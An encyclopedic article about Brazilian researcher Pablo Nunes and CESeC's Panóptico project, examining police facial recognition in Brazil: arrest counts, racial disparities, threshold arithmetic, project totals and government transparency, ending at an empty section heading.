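# Pablo Nunes: Brazilian researcher on public security and police facial recognition

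## Training, career and present role

Pablo Nunes is a Brazilian political scientist who studies policing, surveillance technology and public data on violence. He heads the Centro de Estudos de Segurança e Cidadania (CESeC), a research centre on policing and criminal justice at Universidade Candido Mendes in Rio de Janeiro. He created the Panóptico, a CESeC project that tracks the use of facial recognition in Brazilian public security. He also helps coordinate the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança (the Rede), a network of research groups in several states that records violence and police action. Ricardo Nunes, the mayor of São Paulo, is a different person. His name often comes up in the same debates because his city runs Smart Sampa, a camera network with facial recognition.

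Public descriptions of Pablo Nunes give little about his academic training. The news outlet Brasil de Fato introduced him as a political scientist when it interviewed him about the Rede's work in 2019. At about the same time, he started a single-issue newsletter that survives in a Reletter directory entry, *Pablo’s Newsletter*, where he introduced himself as a social scientist and a researcher on public security and human rights. The two labels are compatible, since a Brazilian degree in social sciences normally covers political science, sociology and anthropology. Neither description includes a university, year, thesis subject or supervisor, and a professional label is poor evidence of a particular degree.

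### CESeC and its people

Researchers with experience in public management founded CESeC in 2000. They wanted projects that would improve the criminal justice system and help governments reduce crime while respecting human rights. According to IDPC's *Center for Studies on Public Security and Citizenship (CESeC)*, a profile of the centre by an international network of drug-policy organisations, it was one of the first academic institutions in Brazil to work only on public security, the usual Brazilian term for policing and crime control. In 2013 the centre added drug policy reform, which IDPC says it pursues "through research and activism". This is relevant to Nunes's later work on facial recognition because CESeC had combined research with campaigning well before he led it.

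In 2023 Nunes was one of CESeC's four coordinators, with Julita Lemgruber, Leonarda Musumeci and Silvia Ramos, according to the credits of a CESeC booklet by Duarte, Nunes and Lima (2023), in *Estudos de vigilância*. Lemgruber, a sociologist, ran the prison system of Rio de Janeiro state in the early 1990s and later served as the state's police ombudsman. She researches prisons and outside oversight of the police. Musumeci and Ramos wrote a 2005 book on police stops in the city of Rio and discrimination in whom police stop. The centre had thus studied police stops before it took up facial recognition, which gives police a new reason to stop someone.

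The same booklet helps explain why CESeC, a centre for criminal justice research, took up surveillance, because the centre's history is much like that of the wider field in Latin America. Daniel Edler Duarte, a researcher at the Universidade de São Paulo, wrote the text, which introduces the academic field of surveillance studies. He defines surveillance as the systematic collection, classification and analysis of data to manage, influence, discipline or monitor people's behaviour. The field took shape in the late 1990s, but later in Latin America, where scholars mostly worked on prisons, criminology and public security. They tended to study policing strategies and treat cameras and databases as technical details, and they were also short of money. According to Duarte, Latin American researchers developed their own agenda on surveillance only in the last decade or so.

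Duarte and colleagues also explain the name Panóptico. The panopticon was the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison or other supervised institution, in which a guard in a central tower could see the inmates without being seen. Bentham hoped that inmates who could never tell whether they were being watched would behave as if they always were. The French philosopher Michel Foucault used the design as a model for how modern schools, barracks, hospitals and factories train people to discipline themselves. Nunes's project takes its name from the design but monitors the authorities.

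Duarte ends the booklet by objecting to the usual framing of cameras as a choice between walking the city anonymously and being safe. He argues that this framing ignores differences between the people being watched, and that new surveillance often renews old segregation and makes marginalized groups more vulnerable. Nunes had made a similar point in 2019, when he told Brasil de Fato that Brazilian police were adding facial recognition to an archaic structure that had always punished Black people more than white people.

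### From deputy to head of the centre

In 2019 Nunes was deputy coordinator (*coordenador adjunto*) of both CESeC and the Rede, according to Brasil de Fato, although he left out the word "deputy" in his own newsletter. By 2023 he was one of CESeC's four coordinators and the coordinator of the Panóptico. In May 2025 Rodrigues (2025), a reporter for the public news agency Agência Brasil, gave his title as general coordinator (*coordenador-geral*). Rodrigues was covering a report on facial recognition by CESeC and the Defensoria Pública da União, the federal public defenders' office, and Nunes spoke for CESeC.

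His title has varied since. *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, a set of slides for the Chamber of Deputies dated 30 September 2025, lists Nunes simply as "Coordenador do CESeC". An author profile online at Reletter in August 2026 lists him as "Diretor do CESeC", creator of the Panóptico and coordinator of the Rede. "Diretor" is the latest title on record, but it comes from a newsletter directory, not from the centre. The change may reflect a new post or just a new name for the old one, but Nunes runs CESeC in either case.

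Nunes has had at least one role outside the university, a seat on the technical council of Fogo Cruzado, an organisation that records gunfire and its victims. He listed the seat in the newsletter in 2019 and may no longer hold it. Fogo Cruzado's work is similar to his own. In slides for the Brazilian Senate, the Instituto Fogo Cruzado reported 1,389 victims of stray bullets, 192 children shot, 954 officers shot while off duty and 359 police massacres (*chacinas policiais*) in greater Rio from 2016 to 2026. It also estimated that 4 million people there live in areas controlled by an armed group.

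### Police forces and their data

Private counts of this kind are needed partly because of how Brazil organises its police. The constitution leaves most policing to the 26 states and the Federal District, each of which has two main forces. The military police wear uniforms, patrol the streets and carry out most stops. They have military ranks and discipline but answer to the state governor. The civil police investigate crimes and run the police stations. Many municipalities also have a municipal guard, which began by protecting public buildings and parks and now also patrols in many cities. A facial recognition system can therefore belong to a state or a city. In an academic study, Maia points to marked growth of the technology in Brazil, including in small and medium-sized municipalities.

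Each of these bodies keeps its own records. Nunes complained to Brasil de Fato in 2019 that Brazil had no single public security system to unify police forces' data, and no reliable figures for comparison. A 2018 federal law had created a system of that name, but his complaint was about what researchers could actually use. He and his colleagues had also asked state governments for the contracts, rules and database information behind their facial recognition projects, and had received no answer. The response was somewhat better by the second half of 2024, when the public defenders and CESeC surveyed all 27 governments. Rodrigues reported that 23 replied, all except Amazonas, Maranhão, Paraíba and Sergipe.

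In a later interview with Brasil de Fato about a campaign against facial recognition, the argument for caution included the figure that 63% of the people police stop in the city of Rio are Black. In Brazilian official statistics, "Black" (*negro*) includes everyone who identifies as *preto* (black) or *pardo* (brown), which is roughly half of Rio's population. This gap does not by itself prove that officers choose people by colour, since where and when police patrol also affects whom they meet. But any technology that sends police to stop more people would expand a practice that already falls more heavily on Black people.

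### How police facial recognition works

Police facial recognition starts with a camera in a busy place, such as the metro stations and bus terminals that had cameras in Salvador in 2019. Software finds each face in the picture and converts it into a template, a list of numbers. A neural network trained on a great many photographs computes the numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give more similar lists than pictures of different people. The software compares the template with those on a watchlist, which may include people with open arrest warrants or missing people. Each comparison yields a similarity score, and the software issues an alert if the highest score reaches the threshold the operators have set. Somebody in a control room may compare the two pictures by eye. Officers then stop the person, ask for documents, and make an arrest or let the person go.

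The software issues an alert whenever a passer-by's highest score against the watchlist is at or above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold keeps all the existing alerts and adds some for people who had scored just below it. A few of these will be wanted people whom the camera caught at a bad angle or in poor light, and others will be strangers who resemble somebody on the list. So a lower threshold finds more wanted people but also produces more false matches, alerts that wrongly identify one person as another. Raising it does the reverse. Unlike a change in the threshold, better software or clearer pictures can reduce both missed and false matches at once.

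Some invented numbers make the scale of the exchange clearer. Suppose 100,000 people walk through a station in a day and ten of them are wanted:

| Threshold | Wanted people found | False-match rate among everyone else | False matches | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7 of 10 | 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | about 41% |
| Low | 9 of 10 | 1 in 1,000 | about 100 | about 8% |

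The lower setting finds two more fugitives and adds about 90 false matches. Even at the higher setting, with an error rate that sounds tiny, most alerts are wrong. Almost everyone who walks past is not wanted, so if the system wrongly flags even a very small share of them, they can still outnumber the fugitives.

The length of the watchlist matters in a similar way. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, between the face at the screen and the owner's template, but a police camera has to compare each passer-by with everybody on the list. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is *p* and the list holds *N* faces, the chance that an innocent passer-by sets off an alert is roughly *N* × *p*, as long as the result is small. With *p* at one in ten million, a list of 1,000 faces gives one false match per 10,000 people, and a list of 10,000 faces gives one per 1,000. A police force that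 adds warrants to its list without changing the threshold can therefore move from the false-match rate in the upper row of the table to roughly the rate in the lower row.

Published figures seldom let anyone work out what share of a real system's alerts are correct. Coutinho (2026), in *Câmeras já ajudaram a prender 903 no Espírito Santo*, reported that cameras had helped police in that state arrest 903 people since 2025, and mentioned a "90% criterion". If the 90% is a similarity threshold, it sets how alike two templates must be, on a scale chosen by the software's maker, and does not mean that 90% of alerts are correct. The share of correct alerts also depends on the size of the crowd, the length of the list and the number of wanted people who walk by. The arrest total also doesn't show how many people police stopped by mistake.

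A human check between the alert and the police stop is meant to catch errors. Specialists cited in Rebello (2026), *Forças de segurança pública expandem uso de inteligência artificial no Brasil*, say a trained operator should validate every automatic alert before police act on it. They also want managers to state in writing, before installing anything, what problem the cameras should solve, how long the data will be kept and how a citizen can contest a mistake. They add that Brazilian authorities often buy the equipment first and write the rules afterwards. The operator may still repeat the software's mistake, because the software selects faces that look alike and people are apt to confuse them too.

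In April 2024, as Rodrigues recounts, the facial recognition system at a stadium in Aracaju, the capital of Sergipe, wrongly matched João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old Black personal trainer, to a fugitive. He was watching the final of the state football championship when military police took him out of the crowd, led him to a room and searched him roughly. He had to show his documents and answer questions to prove who he was before the officers told him about the match. He described the episode on social media, and the outcry led the Sergipe government to suspend the military police's use of the technology. According to press reports at the time, it had already led to the detention of more than ten people.

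## The 2019 arrest count and the turn to facial recognition

Nunes came to facial recognition through the Rede, which began daily monitoring on 1 June 2019 in Bahia, Ceará, Pernambuco, Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo. It was modeled on the Intervention Observatory, which had monitored the federal military's intervention in Rio state's public security in 2018. According to RioOnWatch's *Institutions from Five Brazilian States Launch Network to Monitor Violence*, the network tracked 16 indicators, including crimes based on race, gender or religion, police violence and prison massacres. Silvia Ramos of CESeC coordinated the network, Alves reported for The Rio Times at its launch.

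Each state has its own team. CESeC covered Rio and coordinated the network. Its first partners were a Black organisation working on drug policy in Bahia, a human rights group in Pernambuco, and university centres for the study of violence in Ceará and São Paulo. The network expanded after two years, and the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança (2022) described new observatories, including one with researchers at the Universidade Federal do Piauí. The network's July 2026 report covers nine states: the original five plus Amazonas, Maranhão, Pará and Piauí.

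### How the Rede collects its data

Official crime statistics leave out much of what police do, including most operations in which nobody dies. The Rede's researchers therefore read dozens of news outlets in each state every day, along with social media accounts and messaging groups, and enter each event in a database. In *Letalidade da polícia do Rio é 10 vezes maior*, Ramos, Nunes and Paiva (2019), who signed as the Rede's coordinators, reported 4,764 events from June to October 2019.

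They knew they were recording only part of the violence. In five months they found just 14 cases with an explicit complaint of racism, which they took as evidence of silence about racism rather than its absence. Police activity made up 61% of the entries, which they attributed partly to the strong presence of police officers and forces on social media and messaging apps. A police force that publicises its work will therefore take up more of the database than one that does not.

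The best-known result from those months concerns 2,658 reported police operations and patrols. Somebody was killed or wounded in 28% of them. The share was 49% in Rio, 12% in Bahia, 11% in São Paulo, 5% in Pernambuco and 3% in Ceará. The headline described the gap between Rio and Pernambuco as a tenfold difference in lethality, which is imprecise because the percentages include police actions in which people were wounded but nobody died.

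The Pernambuco figure is also based on few events. Brasil de Fato later reported that the Rede recorded 2,772 police actions in Rio, 2,210 in São Paulo and 358 in Pernambuco in its first full year. At that rate, it would record about 150 actions in Pernambuco in five months, and 5% of those is seven or eight. The difference between Rio and São Paulo is smaller but more reliable, though some of it could come from press coverage if reporters in Rio tend to ignore operations in which nobody is shot.

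The Rede now uses Brazil's freedom of information law to request state governments' records of killings by police. These records give fuller totals but often omit race. Diário da Região's *Oito em cada 10 mortos em ações policiais são negros, mostra relatório* (2026) gives 4,330 deaths in the nine states in 2025, and 3,104 Black victims, or 86.3%. Since 3,104 is 72% of 4,330, the percentage must leave out more than 700 people whose race the states did not record. In Ceará, race was missing for 57.5% of the dead. Missing race data also affects the Rede's figure for facial recognition, which is based on far fewer cases.

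### Counting arrests in place of missing data

On 5 March 2019, Bahia's military police detained a 19-year-old man at Carnival in Salvador, in what Alex Hercog and Paulo Victor Melo, writing in Brasil de Fato, call Brazil's first arrest through facial recognition. Two months later, the state's governor, Rui Costa, told an audience in China that he was very happy with the first results. Hercog and Melo wrote that 37 cities in 16 states were using the technology in some way by the end of the year.

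Governments were announcing arrests but saying little about the systems behind them. Nunes told Brasil de Fato that the Rede began its count because nobody had data on what was happening. His team knew little more than that the telecoms company Oi provided technical support in Rio and that Chinese companies had brought many projects to the Northeast. Asked whether Chinese suppliers were a problem in themselves, he replied that a supplier's nationality would not matter if the contracts, the algorithm and the database were open to scrutiny.

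The researchers searched news reports and the official channels of police forces in every state, not just the five where the Rede had teams. *Retratos da Violência*, the November 2019 report on the network's first five months, recorded 151 arrests in four states.

| State | Share of arrests | Number implied |
|---|---|---|
| Bahia | 51.7% | 78 |
| Rio de Janeiro | 37.1% | 56 |
| Santa Catarina | 7.3% | 11 |
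| Paraíba | 3.3% | 5 |

The published shares add up to 99.4%, which leaves one arrest unaccounted for. The interview with Nunes dates the arrests from June to October, the months of the Rede's general monitoring, while Hercog and Melo give March to October. The longer period is more likely, since it includes the Carnival arrest and the researchers could look up earlier news. *Under growing criticism, facial recognition reaches 20 states in Brazil*, in The Rio Times, makes a more serious error by describing the 151 people as "arrested without reason". The Rede counted arrests that police made with the technology, whether or not they had the right person.

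Drug trafficking and robbery each accounted for 24% of the arrests. Nunes said that nearly all the trafficking cases involved small dealers and that the robberies were minor too. He found the same kinds of people arrested for the same kinds of crime, though he had thought police might use the cameras to focus on murder and other serious crimes. Brazil's prisons were already full of small dealers, and he asked whether the country wanted to use police time and public money to catch more of them.

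His criticism of these priorities does not depend on the race figure and is better supported in one respect, because governments had promoted the technology as a way to fight crime, yet the offences in the count were mostly not the most serious ones. But a camera system that searches for everyone with an open warrant will find many people wanted for common offences, even if no one has decided to prioritise small dealers. Police would have to limit the watchlist to serious crimes to get a different result.

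### The records behind the 90.5%

The study became famous for its finding that 90.5% of the arrested people whose race could be classified were Black. The researchers could classify a person only where a report stated race or included a picture. The Rio Times puts the number of such cases at 42, which fits the percentage, since 38 of 42 is 90.5%. The study has no information on race for the other 109 of the 151 people arrested, or 72% of the total.

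The 42 were the people whose race or photograph a newspaper or police force had chosen to publish, not a random sample of all the arrests. If either was more willing to publish pictures of Black suspects, the sample overstates the Black share of arrests. Even for a random sample of 42, the usual 95% margin of error would put the true share between about 78% and 96%. Classifying people by photograph also differs from the census, in which people state their own colour, and it is often hard to tell *pardo* from white in a picture.

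Geography also affects the comparison. Black people are a little over half of Brazil's population but about four fifths of Bahia's, and Bahia made more than half of the arrests. A system that treated everyone in Salvador alike would still lead mostly to arrests of Black people. The right baseline for the 90.5% figure is the Black share of the population in the places that had cameras or, better still, the Black share of the people police there were already arresting by other means. The study has neither figure.

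Nunes read the figure as evidence about the justice system more than about the software. In the 2019 interview he said that facial recognition speeds up a system that has long jailed Black people in large numbers, and he contrasted the people it jails with the judges who run the courts. Prison figures support his point about who is jailed. The Fórum Brasileiro de Segurança Pública (2021), a research organisation that compiles national crime data, reported that 66.7% of prisoners were Black in 2019, up from 58.4% in 2005. Cameras that find people with open warrants will probably also send more of them to prison sooner. But 42 cases without a comparison group are not enough to establish whether the technology makes the racial gap wider than ordinary policing does.

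### Three possible causes of the disparity

One possible cause is the watchlist. Bahia's system took its faces from the national bank of arrest warrants, which listed about 333,500 people, according to The Rio Times. If police investigate Black people more and courts order their arrest more often, they will be overrepresented on the list, and even error-free software would reproduce the imbalance.

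A hypothetical case shows how much the list could explain. Suppose it holds 1,000 people, 700 of them Black, and police make 100 arrests from it in the proportions the Rede found. On average, 90.5 of those arrested would be Black, or 12.9% of the Black people on the list. The other 9.5 would be 3.2% of everyone else on it. Listed Black people would then face arrest at about four times the rate of others:

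(90.5 ÷ 70) ÷ (9.5 ÷ 30) ≈ 4.1

If the list were 80% Black, the ratio would fall to about 2.4, and if it were 90% Black, to almost 1. The ratio is also uncertain because the sample is small. With the list at 70%, it ranges from about 1.5 to about 10 as the Black share of arrests goes from 78% to 96%. So without knowing the racial make-up of the actual watchlist, nobody can tell whether any step after it was compiled added to the disparity.

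Another cause could be where governments put the cameras and how police respond to the alerts. Nunes said that in 2019 the cameras were in busy places, not necessarily in poor districts: Copacabana and the area around the Maracanã stadium in Rio, and transport stations in Salvador. This is some evidence against the idea that the first systems simply targeted favelas, though passengers in a bus terminal don't represent the whole city either. In a 2022 document described by Brasil de Fato, however, Rio's military police cited violence in Jacarezinho, a favela, to justify more facial recognition, and planned to start there before expanding across the city. Officers can have the same effect as camera placement if they follow up an alert more readily, or check it less carefully, when the person on the screen is Black.

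Finally, the software may produce more false matches for Black faces, as tests abroad suggest. Nunes had raised the general problem of accuracy in 2019. In a passage quoted in *Reconhecimento facial e justiça racial* (de Paula, 2024), he noted that any match is a matter of probability. In Hercog and Melo's version of the passage, he added that faces are harder to match than fingerprints because people age, yawn and blink.

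False matches are probably the smallest contributor to the 90.5% figure, because most of them never lead to an arrest. At a street festival in Feira de Santana, Bahia, in 2019, cameras captured the faces of more than 1.3 million people and the software issued 903 alerts. Police carried out 18 warrants and arrested 15 people. Hercog and Melo point out that over 96% of the alerts led to nothing. Some of those alerts may have correctly identified people whom officers failed to reach. Arrest totals leave out people whom police stopped by mistake and released, so the Rede's figure is a poor guide to who bears the burden of false matches.

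News reports are not much better at catching errors. O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025) gives CESeC's tally of 24 failures in Brazil from 2019 to April 2025. In the city of São Paulo alone, police wrongly took 211 people to a station between November 2024 and November 2025, according to Smart Sampa figures published by the news site Núcleo Jornalismo and cited in *Smart Sampa samba em seus erros* (Miguel, 2026). Problems with face matching accounted for 28% of them, or about 59 people. Another 67% had warrants that the authorities had failed to cancel, so police could have wrongly detained them even if the software had matched their faces correctly.

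To separate the causes, researchers would need the racial make-up of the people on the watchlist, the people who set off alerts, and the people police stopped and arrested, all from the same system. They would also need to know who had walked past the cameras and which alerts were wrong. A rise in one racial group's share between the watchlist and the correct alerts would point to camera placement, or to software that missed fewer of the wanted people in that group. A rise between the alerts and the stops would point to officers' decisions about whom to stop.

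### Later totals

CESeC kept counting, and by the time Nunes spoke to the news site Rápido no Ar, its total for 2019 had risen to 184 arrests and its total for 2019 to 2022 was 509. He warned that the real number was much higher than his team could track. The totals also suggest an undercount, since they leave 325 arrests for the three years after 2019, an average of 108 a year, although the technology was spreading. The pandemic may explain part of the drop because it emptied streets and covered faces, but newspapers also tend to lose interest in an arrest once the method is no longer new. Bahia's own total had already reached 209 by mid-June 2021.

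Nunes told Rápido no Ar that more than 90% of the people arrested in 2019 were Black, and described a pattern of young Black people held for non-violent crimes, mainly drug offences. The 2019 study only partly fits this pattern. The average age was 35, and robbery (*roubo*), which Brazilian law defines as theft with violence or threats, accounted for as many of the arrests as trafficking did.

Official totals have since far exceeded the count. The legal news site ConJur surveyed state governments for *Ainda sem regulação, estados prendem centenas de pessoas utilizando reconhecimento facial* (2024) and found hundreds of arrests, even though Paraíba, Pernambuco, Amazonas and Amapá did not answer. Maranhão reported 105 arrests from January to October 2026, according to Jornal Pequeno's *Reconhecimento facial ajuda a prender 105 pessoas no Maranhão em 2026* (2026). São Paulo's city government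 claims more than 3,500 since Smart Sampa began in July 2024, about seven times CESeC's four-year national total. Miguel writes that outsiders cannot tell whether Smart Sampa repeats the racial pattern of ordinary policing, and cites a master's dissertation by Vinícius Lopacinski that calls for data on arrests by race and location.

Without such data, the 2019 percentage still circulates as if it were current. *Levantamento aponta que 90% dos presos por reconhecimento facial são negros* (2026), published on 10 November by Bonde, a news site in Londrina, Paraná, credits CESeC but gives neither the year nor the number of cases. The article also mentions at least 90 wrongful arrests between 2012 and 2020, in which 81% of the people whose race was on record were Black. Those arrests came from photographic recognition, the older practice in which a victim or witness picks a suspect from pictures,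 which need not involve face-matching software.

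## The Panóptico: what it counts and what it has found

CESeC's arrest count included a facial recognition system only after police had used it to arrest somebody and publicised the arrest. The Panóptico tracks the systems themselves, from the planning stage where possible. In the 2023 booklet by Duarte and colleagues, CESeC wrote that the project now studied how states and municipalities adopt police technology, and which governments and companies fund and supply it. Purchases are easier to trace than arrests because governments normally have to publish a tender or contract when they buy cameras, while police may never mention that a camera led to an arrest.

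The project's documents give two starting dates. The booklet says CESeC has followed the effects of police facial recognition since 2018, while O Panóptico's *Metodologia de monitoramento*, an undated description of the method, says the project has been at work since 2019. Both can be right if the research centre took an interest in the subject in 2018 and its data begin in 2019. CESeC could not have counted arrests in 2018, because the first came at Carnival in 2019. But politicians were already promising the technology. Pereira (2025) recounts in *Dispersão da tecnologia de reconhecimento facial no âmbito da segurança pública brasileira* that Wilson Witzel campaigned for governor of Rio on a plan for thousands of cameras with facial recognition, and travelled to Israel to see the technology.

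### Team and funding

The Panóptico's 2023 staff list has nine people. Thallita Lima was research coordinator under Nunes, Yasmin Rodrigues and Thaís Gonçalves Cruz were the researchers, and Rodrigo Raimundo was the research intern. The other four, led by Caio Brasil, worked on communications. That is a large share for a research project, but consistent with how CESeC often campaigns on its findings. Duarte thanked the team in his booklet but was not on the list.

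By July 2025 Nunes shared the coordination with Bruno Sousa, according to *Portaria MJSP Nº961/2025 e o reconhecimento facial no Brasil* (Lannes and Furuya, 2025). Lima was the lead author of the project's 2024 study of transparency.

The 2023 credits list the Open Society and Ford foundations as the project's funders. Their money made it independent of the governments it monitors, though both foundations also support campaigns to change criminal justice.

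### What counts as a project

A project enters the database when a public body starts to test facial recognition, buys it or receives it as a donation. Private systems also count if their owners share the data for public security. The software has to identify people, for example to find a fugitive or a missing person, or to follow somebody from one camera to the next. The database covers streets, stadiums and schools but not shops or banks, so it leaves out much of the facial recognition that Brazilians encounter in daily life.

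The team gives each project one of eight statuses, which determine which projects count as "active" (*ativos*) and which as "operating" (*atuantes*), meaning they now monitor people. The population estimate is based on a narrower set of projects.

| Status | Meaning | Active | Operating | In the population estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Em estudo* | Planning | No | No | No |
| *Em licitação* | Contracting or buying | Yes | No | No |
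| *Em teste* | Small-scale trial | Yes | Yes | Yes, in public places |
| *Uso eventual* | Carnivals and other events | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Em uso* | Regular use | Yes | Yes | Yes, in public places |
| *Finalizado* | Ended | No | No | No |
| *Em litígio* | In a legal dispute | No | No | No |
| *Sem informação* | Stage unknown | Not specified | Not specified | No |

A town that has advertised a contract but not yet installed a camera therefore counts as having an "active" project. But the team classes every project in a legal dispute as not monitoring anyone, although the cameras may stay on during a lawsuit. The planning status is also hard to reconcile with the entry rule, which requires at least a test, a purchase or a donation.

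The researchers gather evidence from news sites, official gazettes, government transparency portals, social media (mainly X) and freedom of information requests. The public can also send tips through a form on the Panóptico website. The team registers each project, then validates the information, and updates the site monthly. News and social media over-represent governments that advertise their cameras, as they did in the arrest count, but gazettes and contracts can reveal unadvertised systems.

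### The potentially monitored population

The Panóptico estimates how many people the cameras could watch by adding up the 2022 census populations of all municipalities where facial recognition is in use or on trial in public places. One trial camera in the main square of a city of 500,000 people would add 500,000 to the national total. More projects in the same city would not change the total, because the method counts each municipality once.

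The estimate overstates exposure where cameras cover only a small part of a city, since many residents may never walk past one. It also treats light and heavy surveillance alike. Lannes and Furuya list more than 30,000 Smart Sampa cameras across São Paulo, but the city's 11.5 million residents would add as much to the estimate if it had only one camera on trial.

The estimate also leaves out commuters and tourists who live in municipalities without cameras. It excludes cities that turn on facial recognition only for Carnival, although the crowds may be enormous, and systems confined to a stadium or a school. A pilot that used facial recognition to take attendance in Paraná's state schools covered about a million students in 2,136 schools. Many of them presumably live in cities that are in the estimate because of street cameras, but the school system itself would add none. Teachers photographed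 their classes, and software on cloud servers compared the faces. SC Media's *Brazil’s data authority orders halt to facial recognition in Paraná schools* (2026) reported that the national data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered the schools to stop in August 2026.

Lannes and Furuya took a figure of 87,199,001 people from the Panóptico's site in July 2025. It is the sum of the census populations of municipalities that use or are testing facial recognition on their streets, where about 43% of Brazilians live. It is a poor measure of how many faces the cameras scan.

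### Totals from 2023 to 2025

The published totals differ in what they include. In late 2023, Nunes gave Rápido no Ar a figure of 195 projects. Demarest's *Ainda sem regulacao estados prendem centenas de pessoas utilizando reconhecimento facial* (2024), a law firm's copy of the ConJur survey, reports more than 200 active municipal projects in May 2024, most of them in policing and education. Pereira's regional figures for 6 November 2024 add up to 306 active projects.

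Two more totals come from the 2025 report by CESeC and the federal public defenders (DPU). Its summary slides, *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), give 337 active projects, while Rodrigues reported 376 as of April 2025. The slides probably contain an earlier count.

| Date | Projects | Label | People potentially monitored | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 195 | Projects for public security | Not given | Rápido no Ar |
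| May 2024 | Over 200 | Active municipal projects | 74 million | Demarest |
| November 2024 | 306 | Active projects | Not given | Pereira |
| 2025, undated | 337 | Active projects | 81 million | CESeC/DPU |
| April 2025 | 376 | Active projects | Almost 83 million | Rodrigues |
| July 2025 | Not given | Not given | 87.2 million | Lannes and Furuya |
| September 2025 | 442 | Projects | 87 million | Nunes |

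The jump from 195 to 442 is not a reliable growth rate, because neither figure is labeled "active". If the 442 includes projects that had ended or were still under study, the number of active ones may have changed little since April. The increase from 306 to 376, or 23% in five months, is a better comparison because both totals refer to active projects. Even so, the team adds a project when it finds out about it, which may be long after the purchase, so more research staff or public tips could raise the total in a month when no government bought anything.

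The population figures are stronger evidence that the technology spread, provided the method stayed the same. They rose by about 13 million between May 2024 and July 2025, and extra projects in cities already on the list could not have caused that increase. The latest figure is more than a year old.

The number of projects also depends on who buys the system. Bonópolis, a town of 4,500 people in Goiás, and the city of São Paulo can each count as one project. Bahia's state government extended its system to dozens of municipalities, yet Bahia was not among the four states with the most projects in late 2023. Goiás, where many towns had their own systems, came first. São Paulo state's Muralha Paulista programme connects municipal cameras to state databases and alerts, and at least 500 municipalities had joined or begun to join by mid-2025, according to Lannes and Furuya. If each town were counted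 separately, that programme alone could exceed the Panóptico's September 2025 total.

### Goiás and Bahia

In late 2023, Goiás had about 3.5% of Brazil's population but 45 of the 195 projects, or 23%. Amazonas had 21, Paraná had 14, and São Paulo state, with 22% of the population, had 12. Nunes told Rápido no Ar that neither crime figures nor population explained the distribution. By May 2024 the database listed 65 active municipal projects in Goiás, while the state government told ConJur it was only studying the technology for public security. The two statements are compatible because the towns had their own systems, which a survey of state governments alone would have missed.

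Politics explains part of the pattern. Members of Brazil's Congress can use budget amendments to direct some federal spending to places they choose. Delegado Waldir, a police chief who represented Goiás in the Chamber of Deputies, used his amendments to pay for cameras. Pereira quotes a 2023 account of one recipient, Bonópolis, where basic sanitation reached 38.9% of homes and about 10% of residents had formal jobs. When asked about small towns with little serious crime, Waldir said the aim should be to eliminate crime completely.

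The Panóptico's studies compare spending on facial recognition with the services people lack. In September 2025 Nunes told the Chamber of Deputies that facial recognition money in Goiás had gone to cities where between 20% and 50% of public school pupils had no internet access. In some of the Bahia municipalities with the technology, sanitation reached fewer than 5% of households. These comparisons are fair criticism of priorities, especially when a politician chose what to fund. They do not show that the cameras took money from sewers or school internet connections, which would require knowing what else the same budget could legally have paid for and what it would have cost.

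The Goiás state government has since made a much larger commitment, agreeing to pay R$304.8 million, without competitive bidding, to extend a network of AI cameras to 194 municipalities, according to O Popular's *Estado pagará R$ 304 milhões para ampliar o IA Contra o Crime*. An initial contract, worth R$34 million, went to tender. State prosecutors and the state audit court have opened preliminary inquiries after receiving complaints. Such cameras also have other uses, such as reading number plates, so the contract can't be attributed entirely to facial recognition.

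In Bahia, the state government is the main buyer. Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* puts spending there since 2019 at R$600 million. It cites the Panóptico's estimate of what the money could have bought in health care, including 1,500 ambulances and 300 emergency care units. The ambulances and care units are probably alternatives, because at R$400,000 each the ambulances alone would use up the whole sum.

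In Expresso Carioca's *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa entidades*, Lima described the Bahia study's main result on crime. More than 60 municipalities in the state had adopted facial recognition. Salvador had cameras throughout the city, but its rates of street robbery and attacks on people's lives did not change significantly between 2019 and 2022. Lima added that crime rose during a 2019 pilot in Copacabana and around the Maracanã stadium in Rio.

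Neither result shows whether the cameras reduce crime, because comparing one place over time does not show what would have happened without them. The pandemic fell in the middle of the period and probably affected robbery on its own. Crime in Copacabana may have risen for reasons unrelated to the pilot. A stronger design would compare the change in Salvador with the change in similar cities that had no cameras, as the Panóptico later tried to do for Smart Sampa. But governments had promised a visible improvement in safety, and the Bahia figures, at least, show none after several years and hundreds of millions of reais in spending.

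### What governments disclose

In 2024 Lima and colleagues tested how much governments would reveal about their facial recognition systems. They sent information requests to the authorities in charge of 50 state and municipal projects, ten from each of Brazil's five regions. CESeC carried out the study with an internet policy research group. Biometric Update's *Brazilian groups call for ban on facial recognition* reported the study's overall conclusion that police use of the technology did not meet minimum transparency standards.

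Lannes and Furuya report that 55% of the authorities that replied did not name the company that supplied the software, and the same share did not identify the department responsible for the tender. 72.5% did not explain how they had bought the system, and 47.5% did not give the cost. These percentages imply 40 replies, since 72.5% of 40 is 29 and 72.5% of 50 is not a whole number. If ten authorities did not answer at all, the secrecy was greater than the percentages suggest.

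Some of the replies were false or at least badly informed. The civil police of Amapá said they did not use facial recognition, although official websites had publicised arrests made with it. Ribeirão Pires, a city near São Paulo, also denied using the technology after publishing documents for buying it. The city may have started to buy a system and never switched it on, but Amapá's answer is harder to explain. The Panóptico cannot treat a denial as proof that a place has no system, so it has to check gazettes and news reports even when officials respond.

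Secrecy also affects the cost figures. The Panóptico had mapped R$969 million in spending by 2024, more than half of it in one Bahia project, according to Pereira. The report with the public defenders gives a total of at least R$160 million, based on what state governments told the researchers. Bahia was among the 23 governments that replied, yet that project alone is worth about three times the total for all of them. The R$160 million is therefore a very low minimum, perhaps because Bahia left out the project's cost or because the figure excludes parts of long contracts.

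### The 2025 report with the public defenders

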